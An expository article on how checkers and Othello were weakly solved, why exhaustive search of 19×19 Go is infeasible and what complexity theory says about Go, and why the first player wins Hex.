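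Proving that checkers is a draw requires a strategy with which Black never loses and another with which White never loses. Black moves first, and Black's strategy starts with 9–13 (a move from square 9 to square 13). The proof must cover all seven of White's legal replies, because White may choose any of them, but it needs only one good answer by Black to each. This gives seven openings to analyze.

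White's strategy needs one good reply to each of Black's seven possible first moves. The reply to 9–13 leads to an opening that the proof has already covered. White's replies to five other moves each force Black to make a particular capture, which adds five openings. White answers the remaining move, 12–16, with 24–19, after which Black has seven possible moves, which adds seven more. With the seven openings already covered, the total is 7 + 5 + 7 = 19.

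For White's answer to 12–16, the team chose a move that left seven openings to examine. The reply 23–19 would have left only one, because Black then has only one legal move, but human analysts believed that Black wins after 23–19, and a preliminary search supported this. One good move is enough for a proof, but researchers first have to guess which move is good, and a wrong guess can waste a great deal of computing time.

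### Endgame databases built backward

The search did not have to follow these openings to the end of the game, because Schaeffer's team had also worked backward from the end, a method called *retrograde analysis*. A program first listed every position with one piece on the board, each a win for the side that has it. It then listed every position with two pieces. Perfect play from any of these leads either to a capture, and so to a position with a known result, or to endless repetition, which is a draw. With those results, the program could do the same for three pieces, and so on up to ten.

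The finished databases contain the results of 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. They hold about one in 13 million checkers positions, but compulsory captures soon reduce a game to ten pieces, which the databases cover. A database entry can also replace a long search. In one ten-piece endgame, forcing the win takes 279 plies.

The project began in 1989 as an attempt to beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, with a program named Chinook. Tinsley narrowly won their match in 1992 and withdrew from a rematch in 1994 because of illness. The computations peaked in 1992, when the team used more than 200 processors at once. They finished the eight-piece databases in 1996, then stopped because the rest of the problem was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, newer computers repeated those seven years of work in a month. They finished the ten-piece databases in 2005,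 and an average of about 50 computers worked on the forward search in its last year. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, the program completed the last branches on April 27, 2007.

### Proof-number search

The forward search relied on *proof-number search*, a method that Allis and two colleagues published in 1994. Ordinary alpha-beta search examines the tree to a fixed depth, so it has trouble with proofs that are narrow but very deep. Proof-number search always extends the tree where the least work seems to remain, with no fixed depth.

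Proof-number search answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether Max can force a win. *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers* (Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues, 2012) defines two numbers for each position. The *proof number* is the smallest number of unexamined leaves that must turn out to be wins for Max in order to prove that the position is a win. The *disproof number* is the smallest number that must turn out not to be wins in order to prove that it isn't.

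An unexamined leaf has a proof number and a disproof number of 1. A proved win has a proof number of 0 and an infinite disproof number, and a disproved win has the reverse. When Max is to move, one winning move is enough to prove a win, so the position's proof number is the smallest proof number among its successors. Disproving a win requires every move to fail, so the disproof number is the sum of the successors' disproof numbers. When Min is to move, the proof number is the sum of the successors' proof numbers, and the disproof number is the smallest of their disproof numbers.

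Suppose that Max has three moves. The search has already proved that Max wins after one of Min's two replies to B, and has examined none of the other replies:

| Max's move | Min's unexamined replies | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The starting position has a proof number of 1, the smallest in its column, and a disproof number of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Since B has the smallest proof number, the search examines Min's last reply to B. If Max wins there too, the proof is complete. If not, B has failed, so its proof number becomes infinite and its disproof number becomes 0. The starting position's proof and disproof numbers are then both 2, and the search turns to C.

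The numbers depend only on the shape of the tree and the results found so far, so the basic method requires no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. However, storing the tree takes a lot of memory. The checkers team used a later version that searches depth-first and works with a table of limited size. They also used estimates from Chinook to adjust the starting numbers, so that a win was rated easier to prove for a side with more pieces.

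A single proof-number search is hard to divide among many processors. The checkers team got around this by having a central program pick several hundred positions at a time and give them to separate computers. Čížek, Balko and Schmid (2025), in *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond*, tested a new method on the pencil-and-paper game Sprouts. With 1,024 cores, it ran 209 times as fast as a search on one core, or 333 times as fast with a little knowledge of the game. The best earlier method had achieved a 21-fold speedup.

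### How the checkers proof came together

The central program kept the top of the proof tree, beginning with a line of play that human experts considered best. For each position it handed out, another computer first ran Chinook's alpha-beta search for about 15 seconds to get an estimate. If this did not settle the result, the computer ran a proof-number search for up to 100 seconds.

At first, the central program treated a large enough estimated advantage as a proved win. This let it complete an outline of the proof without spending time on positions that might turn out to be irrelevant. It then raised the threshold and repeated the process until every result was proved.

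In *Solving Checkers*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues (2005) describe how they first solved a tournament opening, the White Doctor. They started with a threshold of 125 points, where one piece is worth 100, and had an outline of the proof after a month. They spent the next eight months raising the threshold and looking for bugs. An inspection then showed that the program had left out positions in which one side was at least seven pieces ahead, and finishing those took until January 2005.

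Most of the effort went into turning likely wins and losses into proved ones, including in positions where an expert would consider the game over. The losing side can give away pieces just to delay a known loss, and the proof has to include a reply to every such move. A program built only to play well can ignore these moves until an opponent makes one.

The stored tree for the whole game has about 10^7 positions, and each represents a search of about 10^7 more, so the forward search covered roughly 10^14. Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated what databases or search alone would have required. A database of every position would fill about 10^18 bytes, even with excellent compression. For a search without databases, they assumed a 70-ply game with 23 forced captures and eight choices on each of the remaining 47 plies. That makes 8^47 lines of play, and even a perfect alpha-beta search would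 have to examine the square root of this number, about 10^21.

A computation of this length could easily contain errors. Ed Gilbert, who wrote another checkers program, independently confirmed the nine-piece databases and, by 2005, 30% of the ten-piece ones. The team checked many of the search results with a different solver and compared the main lines with human analysis. For the White Doctor opening, they looked up 428 positions in a standard book and found no disagreement, though the proof gave only a bound or no result for some of them.

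The team also argues that a wrong value 40 plies into the game would almost certainly not change the final result, since the error would have to affect the choice at one level after another. This argument is a good reason to believe that checkers is a draw, but it is weaker support for the strategy itself, which could still lose if it led to a position with a wrong value.

### Othello: predictions first, proofs afterward

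In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and all trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no legal move passes. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

Othello starts with four discs on the board and 60 empty squares. Allis estimated that it has about 10^28 possible positions, 20 million times as many as checkers. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, used Edax, a strong Othello program by Richard Delorme, to prove that the game is a draw. Given enough time, Edax can solve a position with 36 empty squares exactly. With more empty squares, it usually has to estimate the result, and Takizawa used these estimates to decide which positions to solve.

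After ten discs have been placed, there are 2,958,551 different positions in which the player to move has a legal move, counting symmetrical ones once. Edax spent ten seconds estimating the result of each, and longer on those that looked close to a draw. Takizawa's program then selected 2,587 of these positions and predicted a result for each, so that if all the predictions were correct, the starting position had to be a draw. Like alpha-beta search, the selection follows one promising move for the side that needs a good result and every move for the other side.

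The next 14 discs were harder. Takuto Yamana (山名琢翔, 2024), in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, explains that existing programs estimate results very accurately in the opening but apparently could not do so both quickly and accurately at this stage. Takizawa therefore worked in rounds. For each of the 2,587 positions, the program used quick estimates to choose a set of later positions with 36 empty squares that would settle the prediction. Edax solved these exactly. Where an estimate was wrong, the program replaced it with the true value and chose further positions. It stopped when the exact results alone were enough to settle the prediction.

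The finished proof therefore contains no estimates. A bad estimate could make the program solve positions it didn't need, but it could not make a lost position count as a draw.

All 2,587 predictions were correct. Edax had to solve 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares, and searched about 1.5×10^18 positions to do so, or roughly a billion for each. At the speed Takizawa reports, the search would have taken a single 3-gigahertz core about 1,300 years. Takizawa ran it on a supercomputer belonging to Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company.

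Edax saved time by not computing most of the exact scores. Proving a draw only requires knowing whether positions are won, drawn or lost, so Takizawa set alpha and beta to −1 and +1 for many of the searches. Other searches used −3 and +3, partly because it wasn't clear at first that the game would be a draw.

As in checkers, much of the work went into positions that already looked clearly won or lost. Some of them took Edax a long time, possibly because its estimates are less reliable in positions that rarely occur in real games. Takizawa concludes that no estimated lead is large enough to justify leaving a position out of the proof.

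### Checks on the Othello proof

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who co-wrote an Othello program in the 1980s, was surprised by the draw. In *Othello. Solved* (2023), he writes that an exact tie seems quite a coincidence, because many final scores are possible and it matters who moves first. According to Yamana, strong players already took a draw for granted, and the proof will hardly change how people play, because nobody can memorize all the best moves.

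Both Fortnow and Yamana noted at the time that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified the work. The most specific doubt was about Takizawa's changes to Edax. In the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), started by a user named ernest, John Kominek asked whether the modified program might skip moves that a proof has to consider. Delorme read the code and approved the change. It affects only the shallower searches that prepare for the final one, and Edax turns off its risky shortcuts when it solves a position exactly. On 37 test positions, the modified version took 68.2 seconds and the original took 69.4.

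This answers the doubt about the method, but Delorme did not rerun the proof. Hardware faults probably had little effect on it, since the vast majority of the calculations used error-correcting memory. Takizawa also published the code and results, so anyone can recompute individual positions.

### Playing from a weak solution

Playing from the Othello solution takes a lot of computing power. Takizawa's program looks up its moves in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, and then Edax must solve the rest of the game. A typical position from the proof would take one 3-gigahertz core about half a minute, but some close positions take much longer. Takizawa admits that the result is "just above the criteria" for a weak solution, which under Allis's definition must run on reasonable resources. A larger table would reduce the work during play. The checkers proof has a milder version of the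 same problem, since each search takes about two minutes once a game leaves the stored tree.

Because weak solutions like these may fail to exploit an opponent's blunder, Takizawa proposed an intermediate standard, *semi-strongly solved*. It requires computing the exact value of every position that can arise while the program plays its best moves, however badly the opponent plays, but not of positions that arise only after the program's own mistakes.

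Takizawa found a semi-strong solution for Othello on a 6×6 board. The main search covered 43 billion positions, 32 times as many as for a weak solution, but the program needs to keep only 97 million of them to play. An attempt to list every position on the same board ran out of storage after 4.5 trillion, with 11 squares still empty. In Connect Four, with values taken from the complete table, a semi-strong solution took only about five times as many positions as a weak one. No one has yet found a semi-strong solution for full-size Othello.

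### Positions in each game and positions searched

The shares in the table below are rough, because the numbers of positions searched for checkers and Othello include repeat visits to the same position, and the total for Othello is an estimate. On the standard Go board, even the smallest share, one in 7 billion, would be more than 10^160 possible arrangements of stones, which is still too many to search.

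| Game and type of solution | Positions in the game | Positions searched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, strong (Böck) | 4.5×10^12 | all | all |
| Connect Four, weak, with best moves known in advance (Takizawa) | 4.5×10^12 | 9.6×10^7 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Checkers, weak (Schaeffer and colleagues) | 5×10^20 | about 10^14, plus 3.9×10^13 in the databases | 1 in 4 million |
| Othello, weak (Takizawa) | about 10^28 | 1.5×10^18 | 1 in 7 billion |

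## Go on the standard 19×19 board: why the tree cannot be searched

The standard Go board has about 2×10^170 legal arrangements of stones, far too many for any computer to search. This number does not prove that Go is hard to solve, because a game can have a huge number of positions and still be easy to solve. The proofs that Go is hard come from complexity theory and apply to boards that grow without limit.

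### Arrangements, typical games and all legal games

People describe the size of Go with three numbers that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity on the 19×19 board | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Legal arrangements of stones | 2.08×10^170 | exact count |
| Move sequences as long as a typical expert game | about 10^360 | rough estimate |
| All legal games under superko | between 10^(10^104) and 10^(10^171) | proved bounds |

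There are 3^361 ways to arrange stones on the board, or about 1.7×10^172. About 1.2% of these are legal, meaning every string has a liberty. Tromp and Farnebäck's count of legal positions covers only the arrangement of stones, not whose turn it is, any ko ban or the history of the game. Shotwell (2016), in *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go*, points out that a 13×13 board has about as many legal arrangements as the universe has atoms.

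The second number comes from Allis, who assumed 250 legal moves per turn over 150 turns, which gives 250^150, or about 10^360. These sequences have a typical length, but most are full of moves that no expert would play. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *A Googolplex of Go Games* (Walraet, 2016) mentions another common estimate, which assumes 100 legal moves per turn over 400 turns and gives 10^800.

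The third number includes every game that the rules permit, however absurd. Under positional superko, a game passes through each arrangement at most once, so a list giving one legal move for each arrangement can determine the whole course of a game, except for where it stops. Tromp and Farnebäck proved that there are no more games than such lists. An arrangement has fewer than 361 possible moves on average, even counting those of both colours, so there are at most 361^(2.08×10^170) lists, which is less than 10^(10^171).

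For the lower bound, Walraet constructed an extremely long game. In its simplest version, the players use 160 points in the upper half of the board to write binary numbers in black stones, and 160 points in the lower half to write them in white stones. Three points in the centre show which half is in control. While a number stands in one half, the players can fill the other half, clear it by a capture and write a new number. This never repeats an earlier arrangement, because the number in control has never appeared before with the same signal in the centre. Each half has 2^160 numbers, so the game lasts about 10^51 moves.

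Walraet then repeated the scheme inside each half, and again inside the corners, which lengthened the game to almost 10^105 moves. The players can make many of these moves in any order, so there are at least 10^(10^104.77) different games. That is more than a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. The players have to cooperate throughout, and one of them passes on nearly every other turn.

### Counting arrangements without listing them

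No computer could list 10^170 arrangements. Tromp and Farnebäck's program instead fills the board one point at a time and keeps track only of the border between the filled part and the rest. It records the colour of each stone on the border and whether that stone has a liberty yet. For stones without a liberty, it also records which are connected. Nothing else about the filled part can affect whether the finished board is legal, so the program can treat all partly filled boards with the same border as one case and store how many there are.

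On a board with a single row, the border is just the last point filled, and there are three cases:

| Points filled | Last point empty | Last stone has a liberty | Last stone still needs a liberty | Legal if the board ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 12 | 41 |
| 5 | 53 | 60 | 34 | 113 |

Each line is calculated from the one before. An empty point can follow anything, so the 7 in the third line is 3 + 2 + 2. A new stone has a liberty if it follows an empty point, where it can be either colour, or a stone of its own colour that has a liberty, which gives 2×3 + 2 = 8. It still needs a liberty if it follows an enemy stone that has one or a stone of its own colour that needs one, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. An enemy stone can't follow a stone that still needs a liberty, because the earlier stone could then never get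 one. The last column adds the first two cases.

For the standard board, the program has to distinguish up to 363 billion kinds of border, even after merging those that differ only by swapping colours. According to Shotwell, Tromp split the work into nine independent parts. Each part computed the answer's remainder on division by a different number close to 2^64, and the nine remainders together determine all 171 digits. The computation ran from March to December 2015 on servers at three organizations and took more than 250,000 processor-hours. An error in any remainder would almost certainly have produced a total far from 2.081681994×10^170, an approximation Tromp had known since 2006.

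This shortcut works because a string needs only one liberty, which can be anywhere. No one has found a similar summary of part of the board that is enough to work out who wins. A single stone in one corner can decide a fight that starts in the opposite corner.

### How many positions a solver would have to search

Using Allis's figures, plain minimax would examine about 10^360 leaves. Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would examine 2 × 250^75 − 1, or about 10^180. This is still about ten billion times the number of legal arrangements, so the search would reach the same arrangements many times.

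A perfect transposition table would avoid the repetition. Visiting every arrangement once with each player to move would take about 4×10^170 visits, and merging rotations and reflections would reduce this to about 5×10^169. Even these figures hold only if the solver can ignore the history of the game, which is not safe under superko.

Nobody knows how small a share of the positions would be enough to weakly solve Go. Even Othello's share may be too high an estimate, because larger solved games have generally needed smaller shares. The next table therefore compares exponents. For example, if a solver searched *N*^0.65 of a game's *N* positions, the last column raises the number of positions on the 19×19 board to the power 0.65. These figures are extrapolations far beyond the size of the solved games.

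| Solved game | Positions | Searched | Power of *N* | Same power on 19×19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, with best moves known in advance | 4.5×10^12 | 9.6×10^7 | 0.63 | 10^107 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 1.5×10^18 | 0.65 | 10^111 |
| Checkers, including databases | 5×10^20 | 1.4×10^14 | 0.68 | 10^116 |
| Go on 5×5 | 4.1×10^11 | 6.0×10^8 | 0.76 | 10^129 |

Another estimate comes from how fast the search grows on small Go boards. Kharma and Schintke estimate that solving 6×6 would take 10^14 expansions. The standard board has 325 more points, so if the work kept growing tenfold for every two or three points, solving it would take between 10^122 and 10^176 expansions. The results of the two methods differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, so neither is a reliable forecast, but even the smallest result is far too many expansions to carry out.

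### Supercomputers and physical limits

In June 2026, TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers, put a Chinese machine called LineShine in first place. It performed 2.198×10^18 calculations per second on the standard test. At that rate, it could search about 7×10^25 positions in a year if each position took only one calculation, although real programs need many.

| Task | Positions | Years on LineShine |
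|---|---|---|
| Smallest extrapolation for a weak solution | 10^107 | 10^81 |
| Every legal arrangement once | 2×10^170 | 3×10^144 |
| Best-case alpha-beta search | 10^180 | 10^154 |

The universe is a little over 10^10 years old. A computer would have to double in speed about 270 times to finish even the first task in a year.

Physics limits how far such growth could go. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates how much computing all the matter in the universe could have done since the big bang. The estimate starts from a theorem of quantum mechanics by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which states that a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* elementary operations per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. The matter close enough for its light to have reached us has a total energy of about 10^68 joules, counting its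 mass as energy, so it can perform about 10^102 operations per second. Over the age of the universe, this comes to roughly 10^120 operations.

Lloyd also estimated that this matter can store at most about 10^90 bits. The limit might rise to 10^120 bits if gravity can also store information, but physicists would need a quantum theory of gravity to be sure. For comparison, by his deliberately high estimate, all the computers ever built had performed fewer than 10^32 operations by about 2001.

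Visiting every arrangement on the standard board would therefore take about 10^50 times as many operations as the universe could have performed. Lloyd's limit alone doesn't rule out the lower extrapolations for a weak solution, from 10^107 to 10^116 positions. But at one operation per position, a search of that size would still use between a ten-trillionth and a ten-thousandth of all the operations the universe could have performed.

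Memory is a separate problem. An alpha-beta search can run with very little, because it has to store only the line of play it is examining, but it then repeats a lot of work. To fit a table of perfect play for every position in 10^90 bits, each bit would have to cover about 10^80 arrangements. Böck's table for Connect Four covers about six positions per bit. So much more compression would be possible only if the game had a very strong regularity.

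### Why a large game can be easy

The multiples-of-four rule in the counter game is a regularity of this kind. If the pile started with 10^170 counters instead of 21, the game would have nearly as many positions as Go has arrangements of stones. It could be played in more than 10^(10^169) different ways, far more than a googolplex, so searching its tree would be as hopeless as searching Go's.

Yet anyone can play it perfectly, because the same rule still works. The last two digits of the number of counters are enough to find the right move.

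The numbers for Go rule out exhaustive search with any technology now imaginable, but they don't rule out a better method. Proving that a game is hard requires showing that every possible method takes a long time, including methods nobody has thought of.

### What PSPACE and EXPTIME mean

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, so it cannot be applied directly to a single board. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) explain in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* that a large enough table could in principle contain a winning strategy for the 19×19 board, and a program could then look up its moves. They therefore considered boards of any size *n*×*n*. The input is an arbitrary arrangement of stones with one player to move, and the task is to determine who wins.

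Computer scientists group such problems into classes:

- **P:** some program solves the problem in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as *n*^2 or *n*^3.
- **PSPACE:** some program solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXPTIME:** some program solves it in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power of a polynomial.
- **EXPSPACE:** some program solves it with an exponential amount of memory.

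Each class contains the ones before it. Minea (2019), in *PSPACE-Completeness. Games*, explains why PSPACE lies within EXPTIME. A program with *s* bits of memory can be in only about 2^*s* different states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself forever, so a program that finishes must do so within about 2^*s* steps.

Many games belong to PSPACE because they end quickly. A game of Othello on an *n*×*n* board has fewer than *n*^2 placements, so a program can search the whole tree with little memory by storing only the current line of play, although the search takes exponential time.

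A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast program can translate every problem in the class into it. It is *complete* if it also belongs to the class. A fast method for a PSPACE-hard game would therefore give fast methods for everything in PSPACE. Computer scientists generally believe this is impossible, but they haven't proved it. They have proved it for EXPTIME, so no program can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time.

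### How a Go position can encode a logic problem

Lichtenstein and Sipser proved that Go is PSPACE-hard by translating logic problems into Go positions. Their problems have the same form as the statement that a player can force a win, with "there is" and "for every" in alternation. A small example is:

There is an *x* such that for every *y*, (*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or not *y*).

Here *x* and *y* can each be true or false. The problem amounts to a game in which Black chooses *x*, then White chooses *y*, and Black wants both brackets to be true. White wins by giving *y* the same value as *x*, because the second bracket is false if both variables are true, and the first is false if both variables are false. With many variables, deciding who wins such games is PSPACE-complete.

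The first step turns the logic problem into a game in which two players take turns moving a marker along arrows between points. The marker can't return to a point it has visited, and a player who can't move loses. Each variable becomes a diamond of arrows, and the player who controls the variable moves the marker down the left side to make it true or the right side to make it false.

After the last diamond, White chooses a bracket and Black chooses one of its terms. White must then move to the side of the diamond that stands for this term. If the marker has already been there, the term is true, so White can't move and loses. Otherwise, White moves there and Black loses, because the only move from there is to the bottom of the diamond, which the marker has already visited.

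In the example, suppose Black made *x* true and White made *y* true. White chooses the second bracket. If Black chooses "not *x*", White moves to the right side of the *x* diamond, which is unvisited, and Black loses. The same happens if Black chooses "not *y*".

The second step is to build this network out of stones. Black has almost surrounded a white group so large that its fate decides the game. The group can escape only through a gap that leads into a narrow channel, which Lichtenstein and Sipser call a pipe. White extends along the pipe, and Black has to block after each extension to stop White from connecting to a group with two eyes.

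The pipe branches wherever the network does. White chooses the branch at one kind of junction, and Black chooses at another. Lichtenstein and Sipser analyse a junction where White chooses. White's first stone selects a side, Black has to block the other side, White continues, and Black blocks again. If either player makes any other move, the opponent wins within a few moves.

The sides of the diamonds contain a third kind of junction, where the outcome depends on whether the chase has already passed through. If it has, it left a white stone and a black stone behind, and Black can use them to capture the large group. If it hasn't, White has two ways to connect to safety, and Black can block only one. Arrows in the original network may cross, but pipes on a flat board can't, so Lichtenstein and Sipser first replace each crossing with a small network that has the same effect.

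Black can win the resulting position exactly when the logical statement is true. A fast program for judging Go positions would therefore also solve these logic problems quickly.

### Kos make the problem harder

Lichtenstein and Sipser could not show that Go belongs to PSPACE, because captures reopen points and a game may last much longer than *n*^2 moves. In 1983, J. M. Robson proved that Go with the basic ko rule is EXPTIME-complete. It belongs to EXPTIME because a program can list all of the exponentially many positions and label them by working backward. Proving that it is EXPTIME-hard was more difficult, and Robson did it by using kos as switches.

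A ko can represent a variable that is true when White was the last to capture in it and false when Black was. This value can change many times, unlike a choice of path through a diamond. Twenty kos have about a million combinations of values, and each added ko doubles the number, so the players may have to go through exponentially many combinations before the fight ends.

*Paper “Complexity of Go” by Robson* (2018), a mailing-list thread that Mario Castelán Castro started, contains a small example by Marcel Crâşmaru. White's group escapes if (*x* or *y*) and (*y* or *z*) is true, where *x*, *y* and *z* are kos. At the start only *x* is true, and Black has just captured in *y*, so White can't recapture there yet. White captures in *z* instead. This makes *z* true as well as *x* and threatens to let the group escape, so Black has to capture in *x*. The ban on recapturing in *y* has now ended,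 so White captures there. Both conditions are then true, and Black can't recapture in time.

A textbook by Christos Papadimitriou proves that a modified version of Go, which excludes exponentially long games, is PSPACE-complete. Some books and papers say this of Go itself, a confusion that Bob Hearn, who has worked on the problem, traces to the textbook.

Superko guarantees that every game ends, but it can make a game harder to analyse. Robson proved in 1984 that chess and checkers become EXPSPACE-complete when no position may repeat. A program following a line of play must remember which arrangements have occurred, and there may be exponentially many. His method did not work for Go. For decades, as the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports, researchers knew only that Go with superko is PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE, which are widely separated bounds.

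*Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, November 2026) made the first progress on this question in more than 40 years. The paper proves that Go with superko is EXPSPACE-complete if the input includes the history of the game in a compact form. A list of all earlier arrangements could be exponentially long, so the paper represents the history as a logic circuit, in effect a short program, that takes any arrangement and computes whether it has occurred before.

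Bläser and Czerner's position contains two large groups, one black and one white, that share their only liberty. Whoever plays there first captures the other group and wins, but superko forbids the capture if the resulting arrangement has already occurred in the game. Elsewhere on the board, repeated captures move small areas through cycles of four states. By choosing which combinations of these states are in the game's history, Bläser and Czerner control which moves are safe. Players who make any other move, or have to pass, allow the opponent to capture their large group. This lets the history encode a logic problem with exponentially many variables.

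| Repetition rule and input | Complexity on *n*×*n* boards |
|---|---|
| Basic ko | EXPTIME-complete (Robson, 1983) |
| Superko, without earlier history | PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE; exact class unknown |
| Superko, with the history as a circuit | EXPSPACE-complete (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) |

### Why the theorems do not settle the 19×19 board

All these theorems describe what happens as boards grow, and they don't give the amount of work for any particular size. On *n*×*n* boards, Othello is PSPACE-complete, and checkers is EXPTIME-complete unless a rule limits the number of moves without progress. Even so, programs have solved both games on the 8×8 board. Theorems of this kind would remain true even if someone found a fast perfect strategy for 19×19 Go.

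The theorems also concern arbitrary positions, including ones that good players would never reach, such as the network of pipes in Lichtenstein and Sipser's proof. The two acknowledge that their result has no direct relevance to the best strategy from an empty board. Bläser and Czerner show that legal play can reach the positions in their own proof, but only if the players cooperate, for example by passing while their stones are under attack.

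Hard problems also arise in more ordinary parts of the game. In a ladder, one player chases a string across the board, leaving it a single liberty after each move. Beginners learn ladders early, but Crâşmaru and Tromp proved that deciding whether the string escapes is PSPACE-complete. In *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*, Wolfe (2002) proved that deciding where to play next in an endgame is PSPACE-hard even when the board has split into independent areas, each simple enough to analyse completely. These results make it less likely that perfect play follows a simple rule on every board, but they too are about boards that grow without limit.

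Nobody has proved that a short, fast program for perfect play on the 19×19 board is impossible. The main evidence against such a program is still the lack of a clear pattern in the scores of the small boards.

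## Hex: the winner is known, the winning strategy is not

Hex is ultra-weakly solved on every square board, including boards far too large to search. The first player can always win, but nobody knows a winning strategy for the standard 11×11 board.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on any empty cell of a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. Stones never move or leave the board. Black owns two opposite edges and White owns the other two, and the first player to connect their own edges with a chain of their stones wins.

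### Why Hex cannot end in a draw

A full board always contains a winning chain. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) sketches a proof that adds an imaginary row of black stones outside each of Black's edges and one of white stones outside each of White's. The proof starts at a corner with a black edge on the left and a white edge on the right, and follows the line between the colours into the board.

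Three cells meet at every junction. The line arrives between a black cell and a white one, and the third cell is either black or white, so there is exactly one way to continue with black on the left and white on the right. The line can't return to an earlier junction, because a junction has at most two borders between the colours and the line has already used both, so it must leave the board at another corner. The black stones on its left form a connected chain, as do the white stones on its right. Depending on the corner, either the black chain joins Black's edges or the white chain joins White's. The players can't both connect their edges, since one chain would have to cut through the other.

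The hexagons matter because, on a board of squares, four cells meet at each corner, so two diagonally opposite cells can be black and the other two white, with neither pair connected.

### Nash's strategy-stealing argument

The proof that the first player can win is usually credited to the mathematician John Nash, who reinvented Hex in the late 1940s, a few years after the Danish inventor Piet Hein introduced it. It runs as follows:

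1. Hex is finite and has no draws, so by Zermelo's theorem one of the players can force a win.
2. Suppose that this is the second player.
3. The first player can then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and use the second player's winning strategy from then on, with the colours and edges exchanged.
4. If the strategy calls for the cell where the ignored stone stands, the first player already has that cell. The first player places a stone somewhere else and ignores that one instead.
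5. The extra stone never hurts, because a chain that wins without it also wins with it.
6. The first player therefore wins too. Both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy, and the first player must have one.

This proof doesn't identify a winning move. The first stone in step 3 can go anywhere, but only under an assumption that turns out to be false, so it doesn't follow that every opening wins. A University of Alberta page lists 22 of the 49 openings on the 7×7 board as losing.

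Finding a winning move can be hard even when a strategy-stealing argument guarantees that one exists. Bodwin and Grossman (2019) proved in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* that the task is PSPACE-complete for two simple classes of games, though their theorem does not cover Hex.

The argument also needs a symmetrical board, because the first player has to copy a strategy meant for the other pair of edges. If the board is one column wider, a different argument applies, and it does produce a strategy. Here is a board with three rows and four columns, on which Black owns the top and bottom edges:

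```
A A B D
 B C C E
  D E F F
```

Each letter marks two cells. Whenever White takes one of them, Black takes the other, so White can never connect left to right. Black wins even if White moves first. *Solving 10x10 hex* (Pawlewicz and Hayward, 2013) shows a similar pairing for the 6×7 board. Nobody has found such a simple rule for square boards in general.

### Why White cannot force a win in Go without komi

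In Go, an extra stone can hurt its owner, for example by filling one of the owner's eyes. But Black may pass instead of placing a stone.

In Go without komi, White cannot force a win on any board. Suppose White had a winning strategy, and Black passes on the first move. If White passes too, the game ends in a tie on an empty board, so White's strategy must place a stone. White has then made the first real move, and Black can reply with White's own strategy, colours exchanged. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Black can therefore force at least a tie.

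SiouxDenim, fractic and HermanHiddema (2008) debated the argument's validity in *Forum for About The Value of the First Move*. SiouxDenim objected that it works only in games where no move can hurt the player who makes it, which is true of Hex but not of Go. HermanHiddema replied that the argument needs only one harmless move, such as a pass.

The repetition rule must, however, treat both colours alike and allow a pass even though a pass leaves the board unchanged. John Tromp's rules, as set out in University of Alberta slides, allow passes because they apply superko only to moves that place a stone.

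The opening pass also must not make any of Black's later moves illegal. Under positional superko, it doesn't, because the history contains only the empty board with or without the pass. If superko also takes into account whose turn it is, the pass adds one forbidden situation, an empty board with Black to move. Only White could create it, by filling the board with white stones and removing them all by suicide, so the ban doesn't restrict Black. Under basic ko, the argument works if endless cycles count the same for both colours, for example as ties.

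Komi breaks the symmetry between the players. Suppose White has a strategy that holds Black to a lead of at most 7 points on the board, which is enough for White to win with a komi of 7½. If Black passes and copies this strategy, White leads by at most 7 points on the board but still receives the komi. These two results don't contradict each other. The argument shows that the value of Go without komi is at least zero, but it doesn't determine whether that value is 0, 7 or 361.

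### How far computers have solved Hex

Finding winning strategies for Hex requires search, and knowledge of the game greatly reduces the amount needed. In *Expected Work Search*, the program that first solved 5×5 Go under superko needed more than 93 million nodes to solve 6×6 Hex with little knowledge of the game. With some standard Hex knowledge, it needed 26 nodes for the same board, and it solved the 8×8 board in less than four minutes.

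Much of this knowledge concerns guaranteed connections. The simplest is the *bridge*, in which two stones of the same colour don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the owner takes the other and connects the stones. Programs combine short connections into longer ones and stop searching once a connection joins a player's two edges.

A solver can also use connections to rule out moves. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which White wants to connect a stone to the bottom edge. White can do so by playing C2 and then either B1 or C1, or by playing B2 and then either A1 or B1. Black has to interfere with both plans, and only B1 does. The solver therefore needs to examine only B1, and White has a good answer to it at D2.

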